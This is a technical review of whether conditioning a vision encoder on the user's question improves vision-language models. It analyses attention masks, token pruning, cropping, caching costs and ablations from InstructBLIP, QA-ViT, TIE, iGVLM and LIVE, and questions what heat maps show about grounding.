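The order of the image and the question matters less if they can attend to each other. PaliGemma, an open model from Google with a 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder and a 2-billion-parameter language model, allows this. It applies full attention across the image and the prompt, and a causal mask only to the answer (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024, *PaliGemma*). The encoder is still query-independent, but the visual tokens incorporate information about the task from the language model's first layer onwards.

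With four visual and three text tokens, there are 49 possible pairs of positions, and the designs differ in which ones they allow.

| Mask | Pairs allowed | Image attends to question | Question attends to image | Patches attend to later patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, image first | 28 | no | yes | no |
| Causal, question first | 28 | yes | no | no |
| Full within the image, otherwise causal (Gemma 3) | 34 | no | yes | yes |
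| Modality-mutual attention | 40 | yes | yes | no |
| Full over image and prompt (PaliGemma) | 49 | yes | yes | yes |

Beyer and colleagues tested two alternatives to PaliGemma's full attention over the image and prompt. One applied a causal mask to the prompt, and the other applied it to the image as well. Both did clearly worse on average after fine-tuning on individual tasks. This supports full attention as a whole, but a causal mask also stops words in the prompt from attending to later words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting image tokens attend to the question.

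Modality-mutual attention comes closer to isolating the effect of letting image positions attend to the question. In *Seeing is Understanding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the causal mask and changed it only to allow this attention. They trained small models on the same data with several different masks. Some of the results with Qwen2.5-3B as the language model were:

| Training | MMBench (general) | MMMU (college-level knowledge) | POPE (object hallucination) | RealWorldQA (spatial) |
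|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, image first | 66.4 | 32.0 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| Causal, trained on both orders | 46.8 | 32.7 | 82.9 | 51.2 |
| Full within the image | 70.1 | 36.0 | 82.1 | 52.3 |
| Modality-mutual | 73.3 | 40.9 | 84.4 | 54.1 |

This is the best evidence so far that conditioning inside the language model can help, since the models were trained for it and the scores are averages of three runs. But about half of the improvement came from letting all image patches attend to each other, without attending to the question. The new attention pairs also let early patches draw indirectly on later patches through the question, and early words on later words through the image.

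With Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the largest relative gain over the competing masks was on MMMU, where Wang and colleagues found that image positions attended only weakly to the question. The peak weight on nouns was 0.08, compared with 0.24 on the hallucination benchmark. If better selection of visual evidence were the main cause of the gains, one would expect larger gains where attention to the question was stronger.

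Even full (bidirectional) attention within the image doesn't always help. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trained adapters for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and recorded when each run left an early plateau. With the image inside the user's message, the causal run left the plateau at step 647 and the bidirectional run at step 765. With the image at the start of the sequence, the bidirectional run left earlier, at step 895 compared with step 1,230 for the causal run. Each figure comes from a single run.

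### More visual tokens

A model can also preserve more of the image, whatever the question. PaliGemma comes in versions for three image sizes, which produce 256, 1,024 and 4,096 visual tokens. Their scores after fine-tuning on each task are below.

| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (DocVQA) | 43.7 | 78.0 | 84.8 |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 28.5 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
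| Writing in photographs (TextVQA) | 55.5 | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| Objects and relations (GQA) | 65.6 | 67.0 | – |
| Outside knowledge (OKVQA) | 63.5 | 63.2 | – |

Higher resolution produces very large gains on small print and almost none on general questions. Only part of the gain comes from finer detail, and the rest comes from having more tokens. Beyer and colleagues shrank images to 224 pixels and enlarged them again to 448, which gave the model 1,024 tokens but only the detail of the smaller picture. On tasks where resolution matters, this preserved roughly half of the gain.

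Many models cut a large image into tiles and encode each one separately. In PerceptionLM, which Thirukovalluru and colleagues used as their starting point, each tile measures 448 by 448 pixels. The model divides a tile into a 32 by 32 grid of 14-pixel patches, then merges each block of four patches, which leaves 256 visual tokens. An image can have up to 36 tiles, or 9,216 tokens. The one-billion-parameter version scores 90.7 on DocVQA with up to 36 tiles and 51.1 with one. That difference exaggerates the value of the tiles, because the model had finished its training with 36 tiles. Further training with a single tile, without conditioning on the query, raised the one-tile score to 68.6.

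Tiles also split objects, and patches in different tiles cannot attend to each other inside the encoder. In PaliGemma, encoding a 448-pixel image as four separate windows did worse than encoding it whole. Using windows made training at most 5% faster, because the language model accounts for most of the computation.

### Dropping tokens that the question doesn't need

When an image takes up thousands of tokens, most are irrelevant to a typical question. Pruning methods such as FastV, PDrop and SparseVLM rank the visual tokens by the attention they receive in the language model's layers and discard the lowest-ranked. This makes read-out selection irreversible, because later layers cannot attend to discarded tokens.

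*Focus, Don't Prune* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods with random removal and with the paper's own system, PinPoint. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely an answer matches the correct wording. All the reduced versions used 44% to 76% of the full computation.

| Visual tokens kept | LLaVA-NeXT, infographics | LLaVA-NeXT, documents | Qwen2-VL, infographics | Qwen2-VL, documents |
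|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.52 | 66.28 | 73.99 | 93.59 |
| Random sample | 23.87 | 48.88 | 53.45 | 89.14 |
| FastV | 23.06 | 60.99 | 51.30 | 81.06 |
| PDrop | 23.35 | 55.07 | 45.06 | 68.48 |
| SparseVLM | 24.28 | 57.26 | – | – |
| PinPoint | 30.24 | 64.72 | 71.40 | 89.77 |

In three of the four columns, keeping a random sample of tokens did better than FastV and PDrop. Attention weights are therefore a poor guide to which tokens to drop, at least on pages full of text. A printed number may span several tokens, and losing one of them can make the rest useless.

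PinPoint selects whole regions. It slides a window over the grid of visual tokens and uses a small set of trained vectors to summarize each region and the question, then compares the summaries. It keeps the best matches until the area enclosing them exceeds a set share of the image, then encodes that area again without its surroundings. The question affects which area is encoded again, but not how the encoder processes it.

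With LLaVA-NeXT on infographics, PinPoint beat using the whole image and cut the average time per answer from 570 to 382 milliseconds. A preliminary test suggests why. LLaVA-NeXT did best when it received only the tokens from the correct region, and it got worse as irrelevant tokens were added, even though the answer was still among them. With the stronger Qwen2-VL, however, PinPoint scored below the full image on both tasks. PinPoint also had an advantage over the pruning methods because it learned from boxes, generated by a largely automated pipeline, that marked the relevant regions of documents and infographics.

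### A second look at the pixels

Cropping the original image can recover a detail that the encoder missed, which pruning cannot do. Suppose the original photograph is 1,344 pixels wide and the dog's collar takes up 48 of them. When the photograph is shrunk to 336 pixels for the encoder, the collar is 12 pixels wide, less than one 14-pixel patch. A 336-pixel crop around the dog's neck needs no shrinking, so the collar spans more than three patches. The encoder is unchanged, but its input now depends on the question. In terms of the information argument, the system has returned to the image $I$ and is no longer limited by its first encoding $E(I)$.

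The system first has to find the right part of the image, and an extensive search is slow. DyFo, a 2025 method, uses a tree search to explore possible areas of focus and external expert models to locate things. *iGVLM*, which compares DyFo with its own encoder, reports that DyFo raised LLaVA-1.5's average on the MMStar benchmark by 2.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter language model and by 1.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter one. Throughput fell from 13.5 to 0.49 items per second on the smaller model and from 9.8 to 0.47 on the larger.

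A language model that can call a cropping tool can do the search itself. It processes the whole image once, requests a region, and receives the crop as new visual tokens at the end of the sequence. Each crop requires another encoding, so compute increases with the number of crops. Because the crop comes after the question, the causal mask also lets the crop's tokens attend to the question inside the language model. But if the dog itself is too small to detect in the whole image, the model has no basis for choosing a crop around its neck.

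### Why developers keep the encoder query-independent

When a model has a query-independent encoder and a causal mask, and the image comes before the question in the prompt, a server can store everything it has computed for the image, including the keys and values in every layer of the language model. For a new question about the same image, the only new input it has to process is the question's own tokens. Any design in which the question changes the visual tokens loses at least part of this saving.

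| Design | Runs of the vision encoder | Times the language model processes the visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Query-independent, image first, causal mask | 1 | 1 |
| Query-independent, question first | 1 | 10 |
| Query-independent, full attention over image and prompt | 1 | 10 |
| Instruction-aware Q-Former | 1 | 10 (only 32 tokens) |
| Conditioned vision encoder | 10 (upper layers only in QA-ViT) | 10 |

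Abhinandan and colleagues found that an image took up 2,305 tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with about 27 for a question and about 38 for the system prompt. To answer ten questions about the same image, the language model therefore has to process about 2,600 prompt tokens if it can process the image once and reuse the result, and about 23,400 if it can't.

A conversation makes the choice harder. Suppose someone asks about the fence and then about the collar. A conditioned encoder could keep the visual tokens it made for the fence, but these may lack details of the collar. It could encode the image again and replace them, but the server would then have to recompute everything later in the conversation, which depends on those tokens. Or it could append a second set, which makes the sequence longer with every question. A crop also lengthens the sequence, but it is usually smaller than a second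 set, and the model can request one only when it needs to.

The standard design also has more training data available, because captioned images are much more common on the web than images paired with specific questions and answers. PaliGemma's encoder had processed 40 billion image-text pairs before anyone connected it to a language model, while TIE's conditioned training used 37 million image-question pairs. A general encoder can also be reused in many models. Xiao's *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models* lists the same 400-million-parameter SigLIP design, or its successor SigLIP 2, in models from Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Hugging Face and NVIDIA, among others.

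Leading open models up to the end of 2025 encode the image without the question. Thirukovalluru and colleagues name PerceptionLM, InternVL2.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL as examples. In a survey of more than 70 models up to December 2025, Xiao defines a vision encoder as a component that turns pixels into vectors, and lists SigLIP 2 for Qwen3-VL, InternViT for InternVL 3.5 and AIMv2 for GLM-4.5V. Developers have improved such encoders in other ways. SigLIP 2, with 400 million parameters, outperforms an InternViT with 5.9 billion on most benchmarks for vision-language models, which Xiao attributes to better training objectives and data.

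## How much does conditioning gain, and is the question what does it?

A conditioned model can outscore an unconditioned one for reasons unrelated to the question. It usually has extra layers, and it has often been trained for longer, on other data or with more of its weights free to change. Even when a comparison holds all of this equal, text can help through a training effect, an inference effect, or both. During training, questions in the data can lead the encoder to preserve details it would otherwise drop, and it may then preserve them whatever text it receives later. At inference, the user's question can change what the encoder extracts from the image. Only the inference effect supports the claim that the question itself improves the visual features.

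Swapping the encoder's text separates the two. Let $S(a,b)$ be the score of a model whose encoder receives text $a$ in training and text $b$ at test, while the language model always receives the real question. With $q$ for the real question, $g$ for a fixed text used with every image and $\varnothing$ for no text, the total gain splits into

$$S(q,q)-S(\varnothing,\varnothing)=\underbrace{S(q,g)-S(\varnothing,\varnothing)}_{\text{training effect}}+\underbrace{S(q,q)-S(q,g)}_{\text{inference effect}}.$$

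A common control uses the fixed text in both training and testing, which gives $S(g,g)$. That model has the same added layers as the conditioned one and does the same computation, so it shows whether the added layers and computation explain the gain. It can't separate the training effect from the inference effect, because the question is missing from both training and testing.

### InstructBLIP with and without the instruction

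In a 2023 ablation, Dai and colleagues withheld the instruction from the Q-Former but still gave it to the language model. The table also includes BLIP-2, the model both versions started from. IconQA contains questions about abstract diagrams, iVQA contains questions about videos, and VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind people.

| | FlanT5-XL: BLIP-2 | Without instruction | With instruction | Vicuna-7B: BLIP-2 | Without instruction | With instruction |
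|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 44.0 | 45.9 | 48.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 | 49.2 |
| ScienceQA | 54.9 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 60.5 |
| IconQA | 45.5 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 39.7 | 41.2 | 43.1 |
| VizWiz | 29.8 | 25.1 | 32.7 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 34.5 |
| iVQA | 40.4 | 47.5 | 53.1 | 27.5 | 36.8 | 52.2 |
| Average | 42.9 | 45.5 | 50.9 | 37.0 | 42.8 | 47.9 |

Training on instructions without conditioning the Q-Former on them improved on BLIP-2 by an average of 2.6 points with FlanT5-XL and 5.8 with Vicuna-7B. Conditioning added another 5.4 points with FlanT5-XL, about two thirds of the total improvement, and 5.1 with Vicuna-7B, just under half.

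Dai and colleagues found that withholding the instruction lowered scores most on datasets that involve spatial or temporal reasoning, and they suggest that the instruction guides the Q-Former to informative regions. The results fit this explanation only in part. GQA has many questions about how objects relate to one another, yet its score fell the least with both language models. On video, the Q-Former processes each frame separately, so the instruction can help it pick out details within a frame but not compare frames. Withholding the instruction also lowered the iVQA score by 15.4 points with Vicuna-7B but only 5.6 with FlanT5-XL, although the videos and the image encoder were the same.

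The ablation does not test the Q-Former with a fixed text. Removing the instruction removes the question, the word positions that the learned query vectors can attend to, and the computation that goes with them. It also prevents text leakage. Any of these changes could account for some of the 5 points.

### QA-ViT across language models

In 2024, Ganz and colleagues added QA-ViT to several existing systems and trained each one with and without it, on the same data and in a similar way. The table gives the change in score. The general average covers VQAv2 and captions for ordinary photographs, and the scene-text average covers questions and captions about photographs containing text. VizWiz was not in the training data.

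| System | Language model | General | Scene text | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and MLP | Flan-T5-base | +5.0 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| CLIP and MLP | Flan-T5-large | +3.2 | +7.1 | +1.4 |
| CLIP and MLP | Flan-T5-XL | +0.9 | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| BLIP-2 | Flan-T5-XL | +1.9 | +2.9 | +0.2 |
| BLIP-2 | Flan-T5-XXL | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| InstructBLIP | Flan-T5-XL | +0.7 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| InstructBLIP | Flan-T5-XXL | +1.3 | +2.0 | −0.4 |
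| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna-7B | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

In the simplest system, which connects CLIP to the language model with an MLP, the general gain falls from 5.0 to 3.2 to 0.9 as the language model grows. Ganz and colleagues explain that some errors occur because the encoder missed something, and others because the language model misinterpreted what was encoded. A larger language model can fix only the second kind. If they are right, the benefit of conditioning should last longer where encoders miss more, as they do with small writing. The results fit this prediction. From the smallest language model to the largest, the share of errors that QA-ViT removes drops from 16% to 3% on VQAv2, but only from 8% to 4% on TextVQA.

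The same trend appears in BLIP-2, but in InstructBLIP the gains are larger with the larger language model. Because InstructBLIP's connector already receives the question, it also tests whether conditioning the encoder is redundant. QA-ViT helped InstructBLIP much less than BLIP-2 with Flan-T5-XL, as expected if the conditioning were redundant, but slightly more than BLIP-2 with Flan-T5-XXL.

Even small gains can be useful. InstructBLIP with QA-ViT and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL averaged 106.5 on general tasks and 69.2 on scene text, slightly higher than InstructBLIP without QA-ViT and with the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XXL (106.1 and 68.5).

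But half of each average comes from captioning, where the encoder receives only a generic request, not a question about the image. The gains there are still large. With Flan-T5-large, the score for ordinary captions rose from 114.3 to 118.7, and the score for captions that mention writing rose from 96.0 to 106.2. (These are CIDEr scores, which compare a caption with human-written ones and can exceed 100.) The request could indicate that the task was captioning, but not which part of the picture mattered. So the captioning gains must come from that cue, from the added layers or from a training effect.

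For question answering, Ganz and colleagues ran the fixed-text control, training the system with all of QA-ViT's layers in place but the same prompt for every image.

| Flan-T5-large | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.0 | 44.7 |
| Whole encoder trained, no question | 69.5 | 44.9 |
| QA-ViT with a fixed prompt | 70.1 | 45.8 |
| QA-ViT with the real question | 72.0 | 48.7 |

The real question is needed for 1.9 of the 2.0 points gained on VQAv2 and 2.9 of the 4.0 gained on TextVQA. Extra capacity therefore explains very little of the gain on general questions and about a quarter of the gain on questions about text in images. The control covers only these two benchmarks and one language model, so it doesn't explain the captioning gains.

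Changing the training data can matter just as much as conditioning. When Ganz and colleagues trained QA-ViT on question answering alone, it scored 45.8 on TextVQA. Adding captions and documents raised the score to 48.7, also a 2.9-point improvement. We can therefore learn almost nothing about conditioning by comparing two published models trained on different data.

### TIE against an equally trained baseline

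Thirukovalluru and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of this kind. Their baseline is PerceptionLM, which they trained further on exactly the same batches, for the same number of steps, and with the same number of trainable parameters in the image encoder. The conditioned model differs in receiving the question through a frozen T5 text encoder. With a one-billion-parameter language model and one tile per image, the averages over eight benchmarks were:

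| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| PerceptionLM as released | 53.82 |
| PerceptionLM with further training | 60.49 |
| TIE | 62.02 |

The middle row shows that further training alone accounts for 6.7 of the 8.2 points gained, which leaves 1.5 for conditioning. Without that row, conditioning would appear to account for the whole gain. With a three-billion-parameter language model, TIE scored 65.54 and its equally trained baseline 64.25, a difference of 1.29 points.

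Two benchmarks account for 71% of the 1.5-point gain. The score rose from 68.6 to 73.9 on DocVQA (documents) and from 33.9 to 37.3 on InfoVQA (infographics). Scores hardly changed on three benchmarks outside the average: AI2D (diagrams), MMMU (college-level knowledge) and POPE (object hallucination). To explain this, the paper cites earlier findings that the question influences answers on these benchmarks more than the image does.

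The paper gives a single score for each model and benchmark, so small differences are hard to interpret. On OCRBench, a test of reading text, TIE gained 1.7 points with the smaller language model and lost 1.8 with the larger one. The average is steadier, and TIE still led when both models trained for twice as many steps, scoring 62.7 to the baseline's 61.2. Even with twice the training, the baseline scored below TIE with the original amount.

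Changing the training data had a larger effect. Thirukovalluru and colleagues repeated the comparison on Cambrian, a different collection of five million examples, and report an average gain of 2.1 points over eleven benchmarks, which they take as evidence of robustness. But more than half of that gain comes from POPE, where the baseline scored only 73.0. PerceptionLM had scored 85.7 there before the further training, so the new data made the baseline worse, but not TIE, which scored 86.8. TIE was 9.1 points worse than the baseline on VizWiz and 0.1 points worse on DocVQA, where it had gained most with the original data. Over the eight benchmarks of the main comparison, the average gain was 0.5 points.

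### Does the gain shrink as visual tokens increase?

According to the information argument, conditioning should help less when the model has room for more of the image. Thirukovalluru and colleagues varied this room either by reducing the number of visual tokens for a single tile or by increasing the number of tiles, and they trained a separate baseline in each case. The next table gives TIE's gain over that baseline, in points, and the share of the baseline's DocVQA errors that TIE removed.

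| Visual tokens | DocVQA | Share of DocVQA errors removed | InfoVQA | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (patches merged more coarsely) | +10.3 | 21% | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| 64 (only the first 64 outputs kept) | +9.6 | 18% | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| 128 (only the first 128 outputs kept) | +7.0 | 17% | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| 256 (one tile) | +5.3 | 17% | +3.4 | +1.5 |
| Up to 512 (two tiles) | +5.1 | 15% | +5.6 | +1.8 |
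| Up to 1,024 (four tiles) | +3.0 | 19% | +8.4 | +1.5 |
| Up to 2,048 (eight tiles) | +2.8 | 17% | +6.2 | +0.9 |

The average halves from 1.8 with two tiles to 0.9 with eight, which the paper attributes to a weaker bottleneck. However, the average is also lower with one tile than with two.

DocVQA follows the prediction much better. In the first four rows, the encoder starts from the same 448-pixel image and only the number of tokens changes, and the gain shrinks from about 10 points to 5. With more tiles, it falls below 3. Yet the share of errors that TIE removes stays at roughly a sixth to a fifth. The toy model with eight facts is similar, because the advantage there equals the share of questions that the fixed code gets wrong. But any improvement that fixed a sixth of the baseline's errors would also gain fewer points as the baseline improved. The shrinkage therefore fits the information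 argument but is not strong evidence for it.

On infographics the gain grows up to four tiles, probably because infographics are large and their print is small. In a single tile much of the print is probably illegible, and no encoder can recover it. More tiles make the print legible, so the encoder can use the question to select from it. The baseline also makes TIE look better on infographics. With four tiles the baseline scored 48.7, below the 50.2 that PerceptionLM scored before any further training. TIE gained 8.4 points over the baseline, but 6.9 over the original PerceptionLM.

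With eight tiles, TIE's entire gain over the baseline comes from DocVQA and InfoVQA, and it scores slightly worse than the baseline on the other six benchmarks combined. The result is still useful for processing documents with limited compute. TIE with four tiles averaged 68.8, compared with 67.9 for the baseline with eight, and took 0.21 seconds per example instead of 0.24. Both took equally long to train.

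### How much of TIE's gain needs the user's question?

Thirukovalluru and colleagues also varied the text that TIE's encoder receives. TIE averaged 60.29 when trained with a dummy question, a string of repeated letters as long as the real input, and 60.45 when trained with only the fixed instruction to answer the question about the image. Both scores are slightly below the unconditioned baseline of 60.49, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. With real questions but no instruction, it averaged 62.06, about the same as the standard version.

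They then tested the standard TIE, trained on real questions, but replaced the encoder's text at test time with a generic request to summarise the details in the image. The language model still received the real question. The average was 61.54. By the formula at the start of this section, the training effect is 1.05 points and the inference effect is 0.48, so about two thirds of the gain doesn't require giving the encoder the user's question at test time.

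| Benchmark | Baseline | TIE, generic query | TIE, real question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (DocVQA) | 68.61 | 71.33 | 73.92 |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 33.92 | 35.81 | 37.32 |
| Text recognition (OCRBench) | 64.70 | 65.80 | 66.40 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 72.28 | 73.32 | 73.32 |
| Writing in photographs (TextVQA) | 72.57 | 71.99 | 72.57 |
| Outside knowledge (OKVQA) | 56.02 | 55.97 | 55.90 |
| Mixed tasks (MME) | 58.70 | 59.39 | 59.11 |
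| Photographs by blind people (VizWiz) | 57.14 | 58.69 | 57.61 |
| Average | 60.49 | 61.54 | 62.02 |

At inference, the real question improves on the generic query only for documents and infographics, where it adds 2.6 and 1.5 points, about half of the gain on those two benchmarks. Over the other six, the generic query does as well as the real question, and on VizWiz it does a point better.

An encoder that receives the same generic query every time is query-independent, so a query-independent encoder can score 61.54 with this architecture. Ordinary further training on the same data did not produce one that scored as high. Thirukovalluru and colleagues suggest the generic-query encoder for conversations about a single image, where a server can reuse its output.

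However, when the encoder received only the fixed instruction at test time, with no question after it, the average was 60.48. With this text as the test input, the training effect is zero and the inference effect accounts for the whole gain. The paper attributes this to a mismatch with training, where a question always followed the instruction. The generic query keeps that form because it is an instruction followed by a request.

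The split between training and inference effects therefore depends on the choice of fixed text. The generic query is the better choice because the aim is to measure how well the trained encoder can do without the user's question. If another fixed text worked even better, the training effect would be larger and the inference effect smaller. So, chance variation aside, the user's question raises the average by at most 0.48 points over the best fixed text.

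Even so, the low score with the instruction alone shows that TIE's encoder needs a text that asks for detail, although that text need not be the user's question. The captioning results also suggest that the encoder is not simply better at encoding images, since a general improvement should have produced better captions too. TIE's captions scored the same as the baseline's on COCO (136.1), slightly higher on NoCaps (125.9 and 124.6) and lower on Flickr30K (71.7 and 74.5). QA-ViT's captioning scores did rise a great deal, but this difference may be due to the baselines. PerceptionLM had already learned to connect images and language, whereas Ganz and colleagues trained their simplest system from separate parts.

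Two other designs partly avoid the mismatch. A query-conditioned encoder in *Images are Worth Variable Length of Representations* (2025) accepts the word "null" in place of a question and represents the entire image instead of the relevant regions. *AdaLoop* (2026) gives its encoder the question without the surrounding prompt template, so the encoder cannot learn to depend on the template's wording. TIE's result with questions alone suggests that omitting the template does not hurt performance.

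None of TIE's ablations gives the encoder a real question about another image. Training with such questions would keep the text varied but make it irrelevant to the image. Testing with them would show whether an irrelevant question harms the features, as it should if the encoder uses the question to select what it extracts. If "What colour is the collar?" steers the encoder to the dog's neck, the model should get worse at answering what the man is leaning on.

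### iGVLM and an outside test of QA-ViT

*iGVLM* compares several methods on MMStar under LLaVA-1.5's training recipe, which uses 558,000 image-text pairs to align the connector and 665,000 examples for instruction tuning. All models use the same CLIP encoder. With Vicuna-7B, the average MMStar score was 30.3 for LLaVA-1.5, 31.5 for QA-ViT and 34.7 for iGVLM.

| Language model | QA-ViT | iGVLM |
|---|---|---|
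| Vicuna-7B | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | +3.1 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | +4.5 |

MMStar is a small benchmark. Scores in each of its six categories move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions per category and 1,500 in all. With the 7B model, QA-ViT therefore answers 18 more questions correctly and iGVLM answers 66 more. A score near 30% on 1,500 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points, as large as QA-ViT's gain. With the 13B model, only about eight questions separate the two methods, so the large difference between them at 7B may not be stable.

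The Qwen result is harder to interpret. Its average rose from 16.8 to 21.3, but random guessing would score about 25%, since most MMStar questions offer four options. A model scoring below that level probably gives many answers that don't count as any of the options, so part of the gain may come from answering in the right form more often.

The 4.4-point gain also combines the effect of the question with that of iGVLM's other additions to LLaVA-1.5, including a second copy of the encoder and new layers in every block. iGVLM took about 10% more GPU hours to train, and its second training stage may also change the encoder, which LLaVA-1.5 keeps frozen. Testing a version with a fixed text in place of the question in the conditioned branch would isolate the question's effect, as the fixed prompt did for QA-ViT.

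In these runs, another team tested QA-ViT. It improved the average at both model sizes. With the 7B model, its largest improvement was in fine-grained perception, from 24.0 to 28.0, where one would expect conditioning to help. The gain was larger with the bigger language model, the opposite of the trend Ganz and colleagues saw in their simplest system. QID's developers got mixed results with QA-ViT when they used only 1,000 training examples per dataset. QA-ViT's gains thus seem to carry over to another team's setup when there is enough training data, but their size is unpredictable.

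### LIVE: when the encoder is the only route for the question

In InstructBLIP, QA-ViT, TIE and iGVLM, the language model receives the question regardless of what the encoder receives. LIVE has no language model, so only its encoder receives the question. Mao and colleagues changed both the text given to the encoder and the text it learns to match.

| Text for the encoder | Training target | GQA | MMVP |
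|---|---|---|---|
| Specific question | Full answer | 67.4 | 69.5 |
| "Caption the image." | Full answer | 13.1 | 65.1 |
| "What is the category of the image?" | Name of the category | 2.7 | 54.7 |

Replacing the question with a neutral prompt lowers LIVE's GQA score from 67.4 to 13.1, by far the largest effect of any ablation here. The drop shows that LIVE uses the question, but it is no evidence that the vision encoder is the best place for it. Mao and colleagues cite it as proof that conditioning drives the results, yet any system would collapse if it lost its only copy of the question, wherever that copy entered. With a neutral prompt, no part of LIVE receives the question, so it would have to give the same answer to the fence question and the collar question about the photograph of the man and the dog. Ordinary SigLIP encoders of the same size, which also never receive the question,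 score 12.0 and 14.4.

MMVP is more informative, since the candidate texts can reveal which detail distinguishes its paired images. Here the neutral prompt lowers the score by only 4.4 points, or about 12 of 270 test items. Training on full answers instead of category names matters more, with a difference of 10.4 points between the two versions that lack a specific question. On this benchmark, then, most of the gain comes from the detailed answers that Gemini wrote for the training images. Mao and colleagues do not make clear whether they retrained the model with the neutral prompt. If they changed the prompt only at test time, some of the 4.4-point drop may be due to the unfamiliar input, as with TIE's instruction.

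LIVE's best-known result is a 34-point lead on MMVP, where its largest version scores 76.3 and BRAVE, a model that combines several vision encoders with a language model, scores 42.0. The two scores probably come from different tests. Mao and colleagues quote the baselines from earlier work. The category scores for SigLIP, CLIP and similar encoders are multiples of one fifteenth, which fits a test with 15 pairs of images in each of nine categories, where a pair counts as correct only if both images are right. LIVE's scores include 76.7 and 83.3, which are impossible with 15 pairs scored this way but fit 30 images scored separately. BRAVE's 42.0 and LLaVA's 31.3 fit a test with 150 pairs, but not one with 135 pairs or 270 images.

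Scoring each image separately is much more lenient than requiring both images in a pair to be right. If 76.3% of the images are right, the share of pairs with both right could be anywhere from 52.6%, if no pair contains two errors, to 76.3%, if every pair with an error has both images wrong. A SigLIP encoder of the same size scored 37.0% on pairs. LIVE therefore improved on the encoder it started from by about 16 to 39 points on the stricter measure, but these numbers don't establish a 34-point lead over models that include a language model.

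The GQA comparison has a similar problem. LIVE scored up to 71.2, against 63.3 for LLaVA and 49.5 for InstructBLIP. The InstructBLIP figure equals the one Dai and colleagues report for free-form answers, while LIVE chooses its answers from a list.

LIVE's experiments don't include a trained system that combines the question with the image after a fixed encoder has finished. Mao and colleagues tried adding SigLIP's question vector to its image vector, which scored between 12.8 and 20.8 on GQA, but that method involves no training. A small network trained to combine the two on the same 16.4 million examples would show how much of LIVE's advantage depends on bringing the question inside the encoder.

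*VL-JEPA* (2025) describes a system closer to that missing control. The system also learns to match a vector for the answer, but it combines the image and question in a transformer after the vision encoder. Attention in this transformer runs in both directions, so the visual tokens can attend to the question. When a causal mask prevented this, the visual question answering score fell by 1.9 points in short runs of 10,000 steps. The mask also stopped earlier patches from attending to later ones, so losing access to the question may account for only part of the drop.

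## Does conditioning improve grounding?

An answer is grounded to the degree that it depends on the image evidence relevant to the question. Papers on conditioned encoders often claim better grounding, but their evidence concerns three different things: where the model attends, what its features contain, and whether its answer depends on the relevant part of the image. For the collar question, the model should attend to the dog's neck, its features should contain the collar's colour, and its answer should change if someone recolours the collar but not if someone recolours the fence.

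Only the answer's dependence on the image matches the definition of grounding directly. A model can attend to the dog's neck even if the encoder dropped the collar's colour. The features can record a blue collar while the language model answers "red", because most collars in its training data were red. The answer can also depend on the collar even if the model doesn't attend to the neck at read-out, since patches exchange information inside a vision transformer and the token for the dog's ear may carry the collar's colour. Heat maps give evidence of where the model attends, probes of what the features contain, and tests that change the image of whether the answer depends on it.

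### What the published heat maps show

The papers on QA-ViT and iGVLM use Grad-CAM, a method that traces a score back to parts of an image. The score $s$ might measure how well the image matches a word. With $F_{ik}$ for the $k$-th number in the vector of patch $i$, and $N$ patches, Grad-CAM computes

$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad m_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k F_{ik}\Big).$$

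The weight $w_k$ measures how much the score rises with the $k$-th number, averaged over the patches. The heat $m_i$ is high where the numbers that raise the score are large.

Grad-CAM can give a different map for each question even when the encoder is query-independent. In the Q-Former example, the patch features are fence $(1,0)$, collar $(0,1)$ and bushes $(0,0)$. If the score for "collar" rises only with the second number, Grad-CAM highlights only the collar patch. If the score for "fence" rises only with the first, it highlights only the fence patch. The maps differ even though the patch features are identical in both cases. The useful comparison is therefore between a conditioned and an unconditioned encoder with the same target.

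Ganz and colleagues make this comparison for key terms in two questions, one about an ordinary photograph and one about writing in a street scene. For "What is written on the top blue sign?", they find that the ordinary CLIP encoder represents the whole scene, including buildings, cars and people, while QA-ViT focuses on the sign. They say the sharper focus led to a more accurate answer in both examples.

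*iGVLM* applies Grad-CAM to the model's two branches, with the correct answer as the target. The conditioned branch's heatmap highlights areas closer to the relevant regions than the unmodified branch's does. But both branches belong to one trained model, so the comparison doesn't show that iGVLM relies on the right region more than LLaVA-1.5 does. And because the target is the correct answer, the heatmaps show which features support that answer, even if the model would have answered differently.

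Thirukovalluru and colleagues examine attention directly by averaging the encoder's attention weights on the image patches over all layers and heads, then rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. On two scanned documents, TIE's attention is more concentrated on the entry that contains the answer, such as the amount due from a named shop, than the equally trained baseline's. Given the same infographic, TIE attends mainly to numerals when asked how many people someone infects, and more to words when asked for a summary. The text must cause this shift, since the image stays the same. However, the question asks for one particular number, and attention to numerals in general may reflect only the type of answer required.

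The rescaling also hides how strongly an encoder focuses on one region. Suppose the bushes, fence and collar receive 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 of the attention in one encoder, and 0.04, 0.26 and 0.70 in another. Rescaling turns both maps into 0, 0.33 and 1, although the collar's share is twice as large in the second.

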